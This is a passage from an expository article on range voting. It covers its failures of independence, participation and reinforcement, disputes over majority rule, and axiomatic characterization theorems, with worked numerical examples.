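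Supporters of the single transferable vote, the family that includes instant-runoff voting, usually regard later-no-harm as very important. Woodall reports that the philosopher Michael Dummett called it "quite unreasonable". Dummett's view seems right for a rule meant to find compromise candidates, because B can't benefit from being the second choice of A's supporters without becoming a threat to A. But without later-no-harm, A's supporters have a reason to grade B lower than they otherwise would, though satisfying it would not by itself make a rule strategy-proof (free of every incentive to misreport).

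### When voters rescale

Range voting can fail independence of irrelevant candidates if voters rescale their grades when the list of candidates changes. The proof that it satisfies the criterion assumed that they keep the same grades. In the running example, 51 voters give A 10, B 8 and C 0, and the other 49 give B 10 and A 0, so everyone already uses the whole scale. Suppose C withdraws before the vote and everyone stretches their remaining grades to fill the scale again. B is now the worst candidate for the 51, so they lower B's grade from 8 to 0. The 49 keep their grades for A and B, and A beats B by 5.10 to 4.90.

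C finished last, yet C's withdrawal changes the winner, because the 51 voters no longer have someone much worse to compare B with. The reversal requires almost all of them to rescale their grades. If even three keep B at 8, B still wins by 514 points to 510.

Rescaling turns any two-candidate election into a majority vote, because every voter with a preference gives one candidate 10 and the other 0. Majority cycles then make failures of independence unavoidable. Suppose three voters grade three candidates as follows:

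| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Voter 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 15 |

B wins. If C withdraws and the voters rescale, voters 1 and 3 both give A 10 and B 0, and A wins by 20 to 10. Changing the middle grades would not solve the problem, because two of the three voters always prefer some other candidate to the winner, and that candidate would win if the remaining one withdrew.

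Relative utilitarianism has the same weakness, although a theorem about combining electorates gives it some separate support. Range voting satisfies independence when voters grade candidates against a fixed standard, but not when they grade them against each other.

### Blank grades

Range voting can also fail participation and reinforcement unless all ballots are complete or blanks count as the lowest grade. Some advocates would leave blanks out of the mean instead. *Blanks (Xs)*, a page on the campaign site RangeVoting.org, argues that a voter who has never heard of a candidate has no opinion to report, and that a 0 would be the strongest possible vote against that person. The page compares the problem to estimating the sum of 5,000 dice when 4,000 of them have rolled under a couch, where nobody would count the hidden dice as zeros.

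The comparison works only if the people who grade a candidate resemble the people who don't. That is doubtful for an obscure candidate, since friends and supporters are the most likely to have heard of them. STAR voting, a related rule that holds a runoff between the two candidates with the highest totals, counts blanks as zeros. According to the STAR Voting website, this avoids giving lesser-known candidates an unfair advantage.

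Averaging over non-blank grades also violates the participation criterion. Suppose A has a mean of 9 from two voters and B has a mean of 8 from 100 voters, so A leads. A new voter who prefers A gives A 5 and B 4. A's mean drops to 23/3 (about 7.67), while B's drops only to 804/101 (about 7.96). B now wins, so the new voter would have gotten a better result by not voting.

Both grades are below the candidates' means, so both means fall, but by different amounts. When *k* people have already graded a candidate, a new grade *g* changes the mean *m* by (*g* − *m*)/(*k* + 1). The new voter's grade has a weight of one third in A's mean and about one hundredth in B's.

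Reinforcement fails through a pattern that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Here are two districts of 100 voters each:

| | Voters grading A | A's mean | Voters grading B | B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 50 | 9 | 100 | 8 |
| West | 100 | 3 | 50 | 2 |
| Merged | 150 | 5 | 150 | 6 |

A wins in both districts, but B wins when the districts merge. This happens because two thirds of A's grades come from the west, where voters give both candidates low grades, compared with only one third of B's.

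To keep unknown candidates from winning, RangeVoting.org recommends barring any candidate whose total is less than half the highest total. This rule would disqualify A in the participation example, where A has 18 points to B's 800, but range voting still fails both conditions. A's 450 points in the east are more than half of B's 800, so the results in the table don't change. For participation, suppose 59 voters give A 8, one gives A 9, and 100 give B 8. A passes the test and leads by 8.02 to 8.00. If a new voter gives A 2 and B 1, B wins by 7.93 to 7.92.

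In an online discussion opened by Shentrup (2015), *Eric Sanders proposes a new quorum system*, Andy Jennings compared six ways of counting blanks and found that only the plain total preserves participation. One alternative is to elect the candidate with the highest mean among those graded by at least a fixed percentage of voters (the quorum). Under this rule, a ballot that gives A 10 and B 0 can make B win. If B has a very high mean but is one grade short of the quorum, the 0 supplies the missing grade.

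Sanders's proposal multiplies each candidate's total by 1 plus the share of voters who left that candidate blank. Jennings gives an example with ten voters. A has one 10 and nine blanks, for a score of 10 × 1.9 = 19, and B has two 10s and eight 0s, for a score of 20. An eleventh voter who gives A 5 and B 6 raises A to about 27.3 and B to 26, which changes the winner from B to A even though this voter prefers B.

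Jennings would keep the totals and participation. Smith, who joined the discussion, would rather let uninformed voters defer to the others and thinks voters' ordinary caution is enough to stop unknown candidates from winning. Some evidence for that caution comes from a poll described in *Blanks (Xs)*, in which voters graded seven candidates and gave nearly three zeros per ballot, over 70% more zeros than blanks. Such caution makes an unknown winner unlikely, but the method still fails participation, which Smith accepts.

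### Majorities against strong minorities

Range voting can overrule a majority, but theorists disagree about whether this is a fault. Felsenthal thinks it disqualifies range voting, because a rule that can reject a majority's first choice or elect its last choice is unreasonable, however rarely this happens. Woodall doubted that anyone would seriously consider a rule without the majority property.

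Range voting is open to 7 of the 14 paradoxes on Felsenthal's list, as many as the Copeland and Kemeny rules, which Felsenthal recommends and which always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists. Felsenthal cautions that such counts can mislead because some paradoxes are much worse than others.

Woodall was writing about ranked ballots, which show only the order of a voter's preferences. If 51 of 100 rankings put A first, it is hard to argue against electing A. The graded ballots in the running example also show that those 51 voters only slightly prefer A to B, while the other 49 strongly prefer B. The dispute is about whether this extra information should affect the result.

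In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan treat majority rule and respect for strength of preference as equally important principles, and measure how far a decision departs from each. They compare majority rule with the Borda count and plurality voting. If the majority's candidate wins with fewer Borda points than a rival, the departure is the rival's lead in points divided by the rival's total. If the candidate with more points wins against the majority, the departure is the majority's margin divided by the size of the majority. Averaging over possible profiles, they find that the departure is smaller under majority rule than under the Borda count, but larger than under plurality voting.

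Their measures can be adapted to range voting by using its totals instead of Borda points. In the running 100-voter example, the loss from electing A is 388/898, or 43%, and the loss from electing B is 2/51, or 4%. In Felsenthal's five-voter example, the loss is 1/20, or 5%, for *x* and 3/4, or 75%, for *y*. The 43% and 5% are based on points, so they depend on where the scale starts. By these measures, range voting chooses well in the 100-voter election but badly in the five-voter one, where *y* wins by one point although four of the five voters prefer *x*.

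Advocates also argue that a majority can get its way whenever it wants. The Center for Election Science's *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule* points out that voters who insist on majority rule can support only their favourite. The argument is correct when the majority shares a favourite. If more than half the voters give A the top grade and every other candidate the bottom grade, A gets more than half of the possible points and each rival gets less than half.

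The claim is not correct when the majority is split, as in the election that L won. If the 26 voters support only A and the 25 support only B, L wins with 490 points to A's 260 and B's 250. To stop L, many of these voters would also have to give a second choice high grades.

The argument that a majority can protect itself by exaggerating is also in tension with the argument from strength of preference, which relies on grades that nobody has exaggerated. If the 51 voters in the running example exaggerate, A wins, but the grades no longer contain the information that made B look like the better choice. The Center for Election Science replies that a majority that doesn't bother to exaggerate must be nearly indifferent. That may be true of voters who know they are in the majority, but others may grade sincerely because they misjudge the race or think it is right to do so.

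Smith goes further and rejects the majority conditions themselves. Smith calls an outcome best for society if it has the largest sum of utilities. A candidate can have the largest sum when 51% of voters consider that candidate the worst by a little and 49% the best by a lot. Smith concludes that such a candidate should win and that conditions forbidding this are poor.

The conclusion follows if the best candidate is the one with the largest sum of utilities. Majoritarians have no reason to accept Smith's test, because they think each person should have an equal say between two candidates, however strongly they feel. The argument shows that the majority conditions conflict with utilitarianism, which is a reason to drop them only for utilitarians. It also works only if one person's utility can be added to another's.

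Even a utilitarian needs a further assumption to get from utilities to grades. Smith notes that if voters rescale honestly, the best candidate is sure to win when the difference in utility between the best and worst candidates is the same for every voter. Suppose instead that the 51 voters in the running example have utilities of 100, 80 and 0 for A, B and C, while the 49 have utilities of 0, 10 and 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 10, these utilities become the grades in the example, and B wins. But A has the higher total utility, 5,100 to 4,570, so the majority condition would have picked the better candidate here by Smith's own standard.

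Smith also concedes that if a voting system ever failed to elect a Condorcet winner, the public would probably demand its abolition. Smith's answer, like Hillinger's, is to decide head-to-head contests by adding up grades. That answer is unlikely to satisfy A's supporters, who can count 51 ballots that grade A above B.

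## Axioms that single out range voting for a fixed set of voters

Range voting shares many of its good properties with other rules. A *characterization theorem* shows that only one rule satisfies all of a given set of conditions, called *axioms*. It is usually easy to check that the rule satisfies the axioms, and harder to prove that no other rule satisfies them all.

Anyone who accepts all the axioms in such a theorem must accept range voting, but a reader who is sure that A should win the 100-voter election can conclude from the same theorem that one of the axioms is wrong. The theorem therefore can't prove that range voting is a good rule, but it helps the two sides find where they disagree. This works best when no axiom is superfluous, so for each axiom, theorists look for a rule that violates it and satisfies all the others.

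Macé proves theorems of this kind for both grade sets, and Macé's journal version covers both again.

### Comparing two lists of grades

Each candidate receives a list of grades, one from each voter. With three voters, the list might be (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). Macé assumes that a rule ranks all possible lists from worst to best, with ties allowed, and that the candidate with the highest-ranked list wins.

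This assumption already excludes pairwise majority comparison, because majorities can form a cycle, which a ranking doesn't allow. Its supporters therefore disagree with Macé about the assumption itself, though majority comparison would pass some of the axioms below, including anonymity and strong Pareto.

For grades in [0,1], the axioms are the familiar ones of anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, plus *separability*. Separability requires that voters who grade two candidates equally have no effect on which of the two ranks higher. If such a voter changes both grades from 0.1 to 0.9, the order of the two candidates must stay the same.

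Macé proves that with at least three voters, a rule satisfies these four axioms exactly when it is additively separable, with values that rise continuously from the lowest grade to the highest. It is easy to see that such a rule satisfies the axioms. An indifferent voter adds the same amount to both candidates' totals, so that voter does not affect which total is higher.

With only two voters, separability adds nothing to strong Pareto, and the theorem is false. Suppose a rule doubles the lower of a candidate's two grades and adds the higher one. It meets all four axioms, and it produces these ties:

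- (0, 0.3) ties with (0.1, 0.1)
- (0, 0.4) ties with (0.1, 0.2)
- (0.1, 0.4) ties with (0.2, 0.2)

No values for the grades can give the same ties when added and also satisfy strong Pareto. Let 0 be worth nothing, 0.1 be worth 1 and 0.2 be worth *w*. The tie between (0, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.1) makes 0.3 worth 2, and the tie between (0, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2) makes 0.4 worth 1 + *w*. The remaining tie then requires 2 + *w* = 2*w*, so 0.2 is worth 2 as well. But strong Pareto requires 0.3 to be worth more than 0.2.

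The theorem depends mainly on separability, which majority judgment fails. Macé finds it odd that the grades of indifferent voters could decide between two candidates. It is less odd to someone who cares how a candidate's grades are spread, since an indifferent voter's grade is part of the spread. Separability allows a rule to give priority to dissatisfied voters, because the values can rise steeply near the bottom of the scale and slowly near the top. But it does not allow the weight of a grade to depend on how it compares with the other voters' grades.

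### Weighing an uneven stick

In the harder direction, we have to find the value of each grade knowing only how the rule ranks lists of grades. Macé compares this to finding how weight is distributed along an uneven stick, using a balance but no weights.

Suppose the stick runs from 0 to 1 and has a total weight of 1. We find the point that divides it into two parts of equal weight, so everything to the left of that point weighs 1/2. Dividing each part in the same way gives the points where the weight to the left is 1/4 and 3/4. By repeating this, we can find the weight up to any point as precisely as we like.

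For grades, the value val(*a*) corresponds to the weight of the stick from 0 to *a*. If *a* < *b* < *c* < *d*, an additively separable rule ranks (*a*, *d*) above (*b*, *c*) exactly when

val(*d*) − val(*c*) > val(*b*) − val(*a*)

which is the same as finding that the piece of stick from *c* to *d* is heavier than the piece from *a* to *b*. These lists have only two grades because all the other voters can grade both candidates equally, and separability then lets us ignore them.

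The construction starts with val(0) = 0 and val(1) = 1, and assigns the value 1/2 to the grade *z* for which (*z*, *z*) ties with (0, 1). Since (*z*, *z*) ranks below (0, 1) when *z* is near 0 and above it when *z* is near 1, continuity guarantees a tie somewhere in between, and strong Pareto guarantees that there is only one. For example, if the unknown rule added the squares of the grades, *z* would be about 0.707. The next two comparisons would give 0.5 the value 1/4 and about 0.866 the value 3/4.

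The values must also agree with comparisons that we did not use to find them. Call the grades worth 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 *p*, *q* and *r*. We chose them so that (*q*, *q*) ties with (0, 1), (*p*, *p*) ties with (0, *q*) and (*r*, *r*) ties with (*q*, 1). If the values are right, (*p*, *r*) must tie with (*q*, *q*), because both add up to 1. Macé proves this with four voters:

- (*q*, *q*, *q*, *q*) ties with (0, 1, *q*, *q*), since (*q*, *q*) ties with (0, 1).
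- Anonymity lets us reorder this list as (0, *q*, *q*, 1).
- (0, *q*, *q*, 1) ties with (*p*, *p*, *r*, *r*), since (0, *q*) ties with (*p*, *p*) and (*q*, 1) ties with (*r*, *r*).

So four *q*'s tie with two *p*'s and two *r*'s. If (*p*, *r*) ranked above (*q*, *q*), replacing one pair of *q*'s and then the other would make two *p*'s and two *r*'s rank above four *q*'s, contradicting the tie. The same argument shows that (*p*, *r*) can't rank below (*q*, *q*). Similar steps cover the eighths, the sixteenths and so on, and continuity extends the result to the grades between them.

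In a list of any length, value can always be moved from one grade to another until one of them is 0 or 1, and the new list ties with the old one. For example, a list of three grades with values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 ties with 1, 0.3 and 0.4, which ties with 1, 0.7 and 0. Every list therefore ties with a standard list that has the same total and contains only 1s, 0s and at most one other value. Strong Pareto ranks the standard lists by their totals, so the rule must rank all lists by total value.

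The proof needs four voters. For three, the result follows from older work in measurement theory, in which economists such as Gérard Debreu asked when a consumer's preferences among bundles of goods can be represented by adding up a value for each good. Their proofs need a separate value function for each good, while Macé can use one function for all the voters because of anonymity.

### When the value of a grade is the grade itself

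Many rules besides range voting satisfy the four axioms, including the rule that adds the squares of the grades. Macé excludes these other rules with two more axioms, both about ties.

*Contraction invariance* requires that two tied lists still tie when every grade in both is multiplied by the same number between 0 and 1. *Symmetry invariance* requires that two tied lists still tie when every grade *g* in both becomes 1 − *g*. With at least three voters, range voting is the only rule on [0,1] that satisfies these two axioms and the earlier four.

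The proof starts with symmetry. For any grade *x*, find the grade *z* such that (*z*, *z*) ties with (*x*, 1 − *x*). Reversing all the grades shows that (1 − *z*, 1 − *z*) ties with (1 − *x*, *x*). By anonymity, (1 − *x*, *x*) ties with (*x*, 1 − *x*), so (1 − *z*, 1 − *z*) ties with (*z*, *z*). By strong Pareto, *z* = 1 − *z*, so *z* is 1/2 for every *x*. Therefore val(*x*) + val(1 − *x*) is twice val(1/2) for every *x*. Taking *x* = 0 shows that this sum is 1, so val(1/2) = 1/2.

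Contraction extends this to the other grades. Since (1/2, 1/2) ties with (0, 1), halving every grade shows that (1/4, 1/4) ties with (0, 1/2), so 1/4 is worth 1/4. By symmetry, 3/4 is worth 3/4. So (3/4, 3/4) ties with (1/2, 1), and halving these grades shows that 3/8 is worth 3/8. Repeating these steps gives val(*x*) = *x* for every fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and continuity gives it for all other grades.

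Neither axiom singles out range voting on its own. Any rule that adds a fixed positive power of the grades, such as their squares or square roots, satisfies contraction invariance. In the 100-voter election, with the grades rescaled to [0,1], B wins under every whole-number power up to the 14th, and A wins from the 15th on. Only the first power satisfies symmetry, because it is the only one that makes a grade of 1/2 worth half as much as a grade of 1.

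Symmetry invariance on its own allows uneven values as long as the upper half of the scale mirrors the lower half. Macé gives an S-shaped example, in which val(*x*) is 2*x*² up to 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − *x*)² above. A change from 0.45 to 0.55 then matters much more than a change from 0 to 0.1, which would suit voters who see the middle of the scale as the line between acceptable and unacceptable candidates. Contraction invariance excludes this example. Shrinking the grades moves differences from the middle of the scale towards the bottom, and the axiom requires differences that balanced before to balance there too. Adding contraction invariance to symmetry invariance therefore makes equal differences in grade count equally.

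All six axioms are necessary. For each one, Macé names a rule that breaks it and meets the other five:

| Axiom broken | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Weighted sum in which voter 1 counts double | (1, 0, 0) beats (0, 1, 0) |
| Strong Pareto | Constant rule, under which all lists tie | (1, 1, 1) ties with (0, 0, 0) |
| Continuity | Leximin, which compares the worst grades first | As before, (*t*, 1/2) beats (0, 1) until *t* reaches 0 |
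| Separability | Sum weighted by position, here the lowest grade plus twice the middle one plus the highest | (0, 0.5, 0) loses to (0.2, 0.2, 0), but (0, 0.5, 1) beats (0.2, 0.2, 1) |
| Contraction invariance | Sum of the S-shaped values | (0, 1) ties with (1/2, 1/2), but (0, 1/2) beats (1/4, 1/4) |
| Symmetry invariance | Sum of squares | (0, 1) ties with two grades of about 0.707, but (1, 0) beats two grades of about 0.293 |

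Where the table shows only two grades, the other voters grade both candidates equally.

### Odd rankings on a short list of grades

The halving argument needs a continuous scale, because the grade halfway in value between two others may not exist on a finite list. Macé shows with an example that anonymity, strong Pareto and separability are then too weak to guarantee an additively separable rule. Two voters use the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the rule ranks the possible pairs of grades, from worst to best, as

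11, 12, 13, 22, 23, 14, 24, 33, 34, 44

where 12 also stands for 21, and so on. The ranking is anonymous, and raising either grade always moves a pair up. Separability holds too, because if one voter is indifferent, the candidate with the higher grade from the other voter always wins.

If the grades had values *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ and *v*₄, the ranking would require

- *v*₁ + *v*₃ < 2*v*₂, since 13 is below 22
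- *v*₂ + *v*₃ < *v*₁ + *v*₄, since 23 is below 14
- *v*₂ + *v*₄ < 2*v*₃, since 24 is below 33

Adding these inequalities gives *v*₁ + 2*v*₂ + 2*v*₃ + *v*₄ on both sides. A number can't be smaller than itself, so no values fit the ranking.

The example is adapted from *Ranking Committees, Income Streams or Multisets*, in which Sertel and Slinko study how to rank committees given only someone's ranking of the members' parties. The members' parties correspond to the grades a candidate receives, regardless of which voter gave which grade. For two voters and four grades, they find 12 rankings that meet the three axioms and have no ties except between lists containing the same grades. For two of the 12, no values for the grades fit the ranking.

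The ranking in this example cannot be extended to three voters while keeping separability. Since 13 is below 22, adding a third voter who gives both candidates 4 would put 134 below 224. Likewise, 24 is below 33, so a third grade of 2 would put 224 below 233, and 23 is below 14, so a third grade of 3 would put 233 below 134. The three lists would then form a cycle, which a ranking cannot contain.

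With three voters, however, some rankings are not additively separable, meaning that they cannot be produced by giving each grade a value and adding the values up. Sertel and Slinko describe one that places 332 above 411, 311 above 222 and 421 above 333. The three winning lists contain the same grades as the three losing lists, except that one 2 has become a 1. The winners would therefore have a lower total than the losers whatever values the grades had. With three voters and four grades, 48 of the 128 rankings without extra ties are not additively separable.

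Sertel and Slinko also prove that any such ranking breaks down once there are enough voters. For a ranking with two voters and four grades, their general bound is 2,048 voters, although three are enough. This is one reason theorems that use reinforcement, and so allow the electorate to grow, avoid the problem. For a fixed electorate, theorists can add axioms called cancellation conditions. A finite number of these is enough for any given number of voters and grades, but no finite list covers every case.

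With three grades there are no odd rankings. Sertel and Slinko prove that every ranking that meets the axioms corresponds to some position of the middle grade between the bottom and the top. Because the number of voters is finite, many positions give the same ranking. Counting rankings with ties, their formula gives 3 rankings for two voters, 7 for three voters and 6,087 for a hundred, and only one of the 6,087 places the middle grade exactly halfway.

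### One step up cancels one step down

For finite lists, Macé replaces separability with *compensation*, an axiom that fixes the spacing directly. It requires that if one voter raises a candidate's grade by one step and another lowers it by one step, the new list ties with the old one. The theorem is that only range voting with the grades numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on satisfies both strong Pareto and compensation.

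The proof is much shorter than the one for [0,1]. If two lists have the same total, a series of compensating steps turns one into the other. For example, (4, 1, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1) and then (2, 2, 2). Each step gives a list that ties with the one before it, so lists with equal totals tie. If one list has a higher total, we can lower its grades one step at a time until the totals are equal. The original list beats the lowered one by strong Pareto, and the lowered one ties with the other list, so the original list wins. Anonymity is not a separate axiom here because exchanging two voters' grades leaves the total unchanged.

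Macé also proves that range voting with evenly spaced grades is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and a less direct axiom, *independence of a common increase*. This axiom requires that if one voter raises the grades of two candidates by one step each, their order stays the same.

To prove this, we only need to derive compensation. Take two voters and the grades Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent. By anonymity, (Poor, Good) ties with (Good, Poor). If the second voter raises both grades by one step, the pairs become (Poor, Excellent) and (Good, Fair), which must still tie. By anonymity, (Good, Fair) also ties with (Fair, Good), so (Poor, Excellent) ties with (Fair, Good), as compensation requires. The same argument works for any two grades that can move one step in opposite directions.

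Every axiom is needed here too. A weighted sum of the numbered grades fails only anonymity, the constant rule fails only strong Pareto, and leximin fails only the common-increase axiom.

Leximin is additively separable on a finite list of grades. It can be written as a sum of values whose steps shrink quickly enough as the grades rise. With 100 voters, each step up the scale can be worth a hundredth of the step below it, and then even large gains for everyone else can't make up for a lower worst grade. Range voting and leximin can therefore use the same ballots and both add up values, differing only in how those values are spaced.

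### Equal steps between words

The theorems for finite lists apply to words as well as numbers, which Macé counts as an advantage. But they don't derive equal spacing from weaker assumptions. For an additively separable rule, compensation means that every step has the same value. The common-increase axiom also requires equal steps, though less obviously. Separability already covers the case where the voter grades both candidates equally, but the axiom also applies when the grades differ. If a voter raises one candidate from Poor to Fair and another from Good to Excellent, the axiom treats the two increases as equal.

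Compensation is hard to accept for some scales. Journal referees often choose between Reject, Major Revision, Minor Revision and Accept. Under compensation, a paper with one Reject and one Accept must tie with a paper with one Major Revision and one Minor Revision, but an editor could reasonably prefer the second paper. Macé reports an argument by Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues that leximin describes such editorial decisions fairly well.

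Gaertner and Xu (2012), in *A general scoring rule*, had already characterized the same kind of count. In their model, each voter sorts the candidates into *n* categories worth *n* points down to 1, and the candidate with the most points wins. They use a monotonicity condition and a multi-stage cancellation property. According to Macé, the cancellation property has the same role as compensation, so it is the contestable assumption here too.

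Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, apply this scoring rule to the choice between scientific theories, with criteria such as simplicity and accuracy in place of voters. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, also has scientists give verbal grades instead of rankings, but on a common ordinal scale. Such a scale fixes the order of the grades but not the distances between them, so justifying compensation requires a further assumption.

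A defender of equal spacing can appeal to simplicity instead. In *How to organize evaluation voting?*, a summary for general readers, Macé points out that the count under range voting is easy to understand because a slightly higher grade always has the same effect. The organisers could also print the numbers next to the words, so voters know how much each step counts. This is a good practical answer, but it makes equal spacing a convention that the organisers choose, and voters who took the words literally might have graded differently.

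The problem is smallest with three grades. Alcantud and Laruelle (2014), in *Dis&approval voting*, study ballots on which a voter can approve a candidate, disapprove or do neither, for 1, −1 or 0 points. Their theorem lets the number of voters vary, and it singles out this count with three axioms:

- Compensation: if every candidate has as many approvals as disapprovals, all of them win.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the candidates whom that voter places highest win.
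- Consistency, which is their name for reinforcement.

This form of compensation is weaker than the axiom in Macé because it applies only when approvals and disapprovals balance for every candidate, but it is enough when combined with consistency. An even weaker axiom, *cancellation*, would not be enough. It requires a tie among all candidates only if they all have the same number of approvals and the same number of disapprovals. Alcantud and Laruelle show that a rule that gives 2 points for an approval and −1 for a disapproval satisfies cancellation, faithfulness and consistency. This rule can choose a different winner from equal spacing. If one candidate has 1 approval and 5 neutral grades, and another has 3 approvals and 3 disapprovals, the first wins by 1 point to 0 under equal spacing, but the second wins by 3 points to 2 when approvals count double.

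Compensation has some support from parliamentary practice. In Britain, two MPs from opposing parties can agree to miss a vote together, called *pairing*, because their votes would cancel out. Similarly, Alcantud and Laruelle prove that adding a ballot together with its exact opposite never changes the winners under their rule. With three grades, this kind of balance is enough to fix the spacing, because the neutral grade must lie halfway between the other two. It is not enough with five grades, because opposite ballots also cancel when the values are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, where the outer steps are twice as large as the inner ones.

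### From two candidates to a whole election

The theorems so far are about ways of ranking lists of grades. An election rule receives the whole profile, so its comparison of two candidates could also depend on the other candidates. Macé defines a *general rule* as any procedure that picks one or more winners from each profile, and asks when such a rule amounts to ranking the candidates' lists. With at least three candidates, this happens exactly when the rule meets two axioms.

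*Pareto indifference* requires that if two candidates have identical lists of grades, either both win or neither does. *Binary independence* applies when two candidates, *x* and *y*, each have the same list of grades in both of two elections, even if the other candidates' grades differ. If *x* is among the winners of one election and *y* is among the winners of the other, then *x* and *y* must both be among the winners of each election.

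The proof builds a ranking of lists from the winners. List *u* counts as at least as good as list *v* if, in some election, a candidate with *u* wins while a candidate with *v* is running. Macé first uses a third candidate, to whom a list can be copied, to show that it doesn't matter which candidates hold the two lists. The ranking must also be free of cycles. Suppose *u* is at least as good as *v*, and *v* is at least as good as *w*. Consider an election in which one candidate has *u*, one has *v* and all the others have *w*. If a candidate with *w* wins, the axioms require the candidate with *v* to win too, and if the candidate with *v* wins, they require the candidate with *u* to win too. The candidate with *u* is therefore always among the winners, so *u* is at least as good as *w*.

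The earlier axioms, applied to whole profiles, then characterize range voting among all general rules. When grades come from [0,1], Pareto indifference need not be assumed, because it follows from binary independence, strong Pareto and continuity. It does have to be assumed when grades come from a finite list. Otherwise, a rule that adds up evenly spaced grades and breaks every tie in favor of the candidate who comes first in a fixed order would also meet all the axioms.

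Relative utilitarianism satisfies Pareto indifference but fails binary independence. It elects B in the 100-voter election. If the 51 voters who favour A give C an 8 instead of a 0, their grades for A, B and C rescale to 10, 0 and 0. A then wins, although nobody has changed a grade for A or B. Under range voting, C rises to 653 points and B still wins.

Macé considers both axioms mild and sees no clear reason to rescale grades when voters already share a scale. But anyone who thinks voters grade candidates against each other, rather than against a fixed standard, has a reason to reject binary independence, the axiom that separates range voting from relative utilitarianism.

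## Axioms that single out range voting when electorates are combined

Macé's theorems compare candidates for a fixed list of voters. Other work lets the electorate grow and relies on reinforcement, the condition that if two electorates have any chosen candidates in common, the combined electorate chooses exactly those common candidates.

Macé notes that reinforcement implies separability. If a voter grades *x* and *y* equally, the two tie in an electorate containing only that voter, so merging it with the other voters can't change which of the two is ahead.

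Reinforcement also excludes the odd rankings that separability allows. The two-voter ranking in the previous section put 13 below 22, 23 below 14 and 24 below 33. Suppose three districts of two voters each produce these results, with *x* getting the lower list in each district and *y* the higher one. Since *y* wins every district, reinforcement requires *y* to win overall. But across all six voters, *x* and *y* have each received the grades 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so they tie under any anonymous ranking of grade lists.

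### From rankings to any kind of ballot

Under a *scoring rule*, each possible ballot gives each candidate a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. John H. Smith (not the Smith who wrote *Range voting*) and H. Peyton Young derived these rules from reinforcement for elections in which voters rank the candidates. Smith's 1973 paper covered rules that rank all the candidates, while Young's 1975 paper covered rules that only choose a set of winners. Young's axioms were anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and a form of continuity.

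In *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* (1995), Myerson objected that requiring ballots to be rankings excludes approval voting. Suppose two voters both rank A > B > C, but one has utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 for the three candidates and the other has 1, 0.9 and 0. If every pair of candidates is equally likely to be in a close race, the first voter does best to approve only A, and the second does best to approve A and B.

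Myerson allows any finite set of ballots, which could be rankings, grades or coloured cards. The result depends only on how many voters cast each kind, so anonymity holds automatically. Neutrality requires that whenever the candidates exchange names, we can relabel the ballots so that the results change in the same way.

The third axiom, after neutrality and reinforcement, is *overwhelming majority*. If we add enough copies of one group to an electorate, only candidates whom that group elects on its own can win. If the group's own result is a tie, the other voters may still decide among the tied candidates.

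Myerson proves that every rule satisfying these three axioms is a scoring rule. Range voting with a finite list of grades is a scoring rule, but so are plurality voting, approval voting and the Borda count.

### Why merging leads to adding

An example with two kinds of ballot shows where the scores come from. Suppose red ballots alone elect A, blue ballots alone elect B, and the candidates tie when there are 3 red and 2 blue. By reinforcement, they also tie at 6 red and 4 blue, and at 300 red and 200 blue. If we add red ballots to any of these ties, A wins. One blue ballot is therefore worth one and a half red ones in an electorate of any size. We can score the election by giving A 2 points for each red ballot and B 3 points for each blue one.

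With more kinds of ballot, Myerson looks at every change from an electorate that elects only A to one that elects only B. Each change is a list of numbers, such as 4 more ballots of one kind and 2 fewer of another. The key step is that these changes can never add up to zero. If some of them did, merging their A-electing electorates would give exactly the same ballots as merging their B-electing ones. Reinforcement would then require the merged electorate to elect only A and also only B.

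Because the changes can't cancel, even if we count some of them several times, there is a plane through zero with every change either on it or on one side of it. The plane's equation has one coefficient for each kind of ballot, which is that ballot's weight for B against A. B can win only if the sum of these weights over all the ballots is at least zero.

So far, each pair of candidates has its own weights, and there may be no single set of scores that matches them all. In an example from Myerson, voters cast red, yellow or blue ballots in an election with four candidates. Candidate 2 needs at least twice as many blue ballots as red to match candidate 1. Candidate 3 needs twice as many red as yellow to match candidate 2, and candidate 1 needs twice as many yellow as blue to match candidate 3. If the three colours are equally common, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, which no set of scores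 could produce. The rule still produces a winner, because candidate 4 beats all three whenever this cycle occurs.

Pivato (2011), in *Variable-population voting rules*, calls rules with pairwise weights *balance rules* and proves that they are exactly the rules that satisfy reinforcement. Neutrality makes each pairwise weight equal to the difference between the two candidates' scores, up to a constant multiplier.

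Reinforcement also has a justification that does not involve merging districts. Myerson considers a bloc of voters deciding whether to change their ballots, and requires that if the change can make *y* win instead of *x* in one situation, it can't make *x* win instead of *y* in another. If all candidates tie when nobody votes, this requirement is equivalent to reinforcement. Majority judgment violates it. In the earlier example, a ballot with 1 for A and 2 for B changed the winner from B to A, but the same ballot elects B when nobody else votes.

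### The conflict with Condorcet winners

No anonymous and neutral rule can satisfy both reinforcement and the Condorcet winner condition. We can show this by adding nine voters to the 100-voter election. Three of them rank A > C > B, three rank C > B > A and three rank B > A > C. Replacing A with C, C with B and B with A produces the same nine rankings, so an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie when only these nine vote.

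A rule that satisfies the Condorcet winner condition elects A from the original 100. By reinforcement, A must then win among all 109. But B now beats A by 55 to 54 and C by 103 to 6, so B is the Condorcet winner.

Range voting avoids the conflict by electing B both times. If the nine newcomers give 10, 5 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, each candidate gains 45 points and B's lead stays at 388.

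A majoritarian can reject the seemingly obvious claim that nine evenly divided voters should not change the result, because six of the nine prefer B to A. Anyone who thinks such comparisons should decide elections has a good reason to reject reinforcement and every theorem in this section that depends on it.

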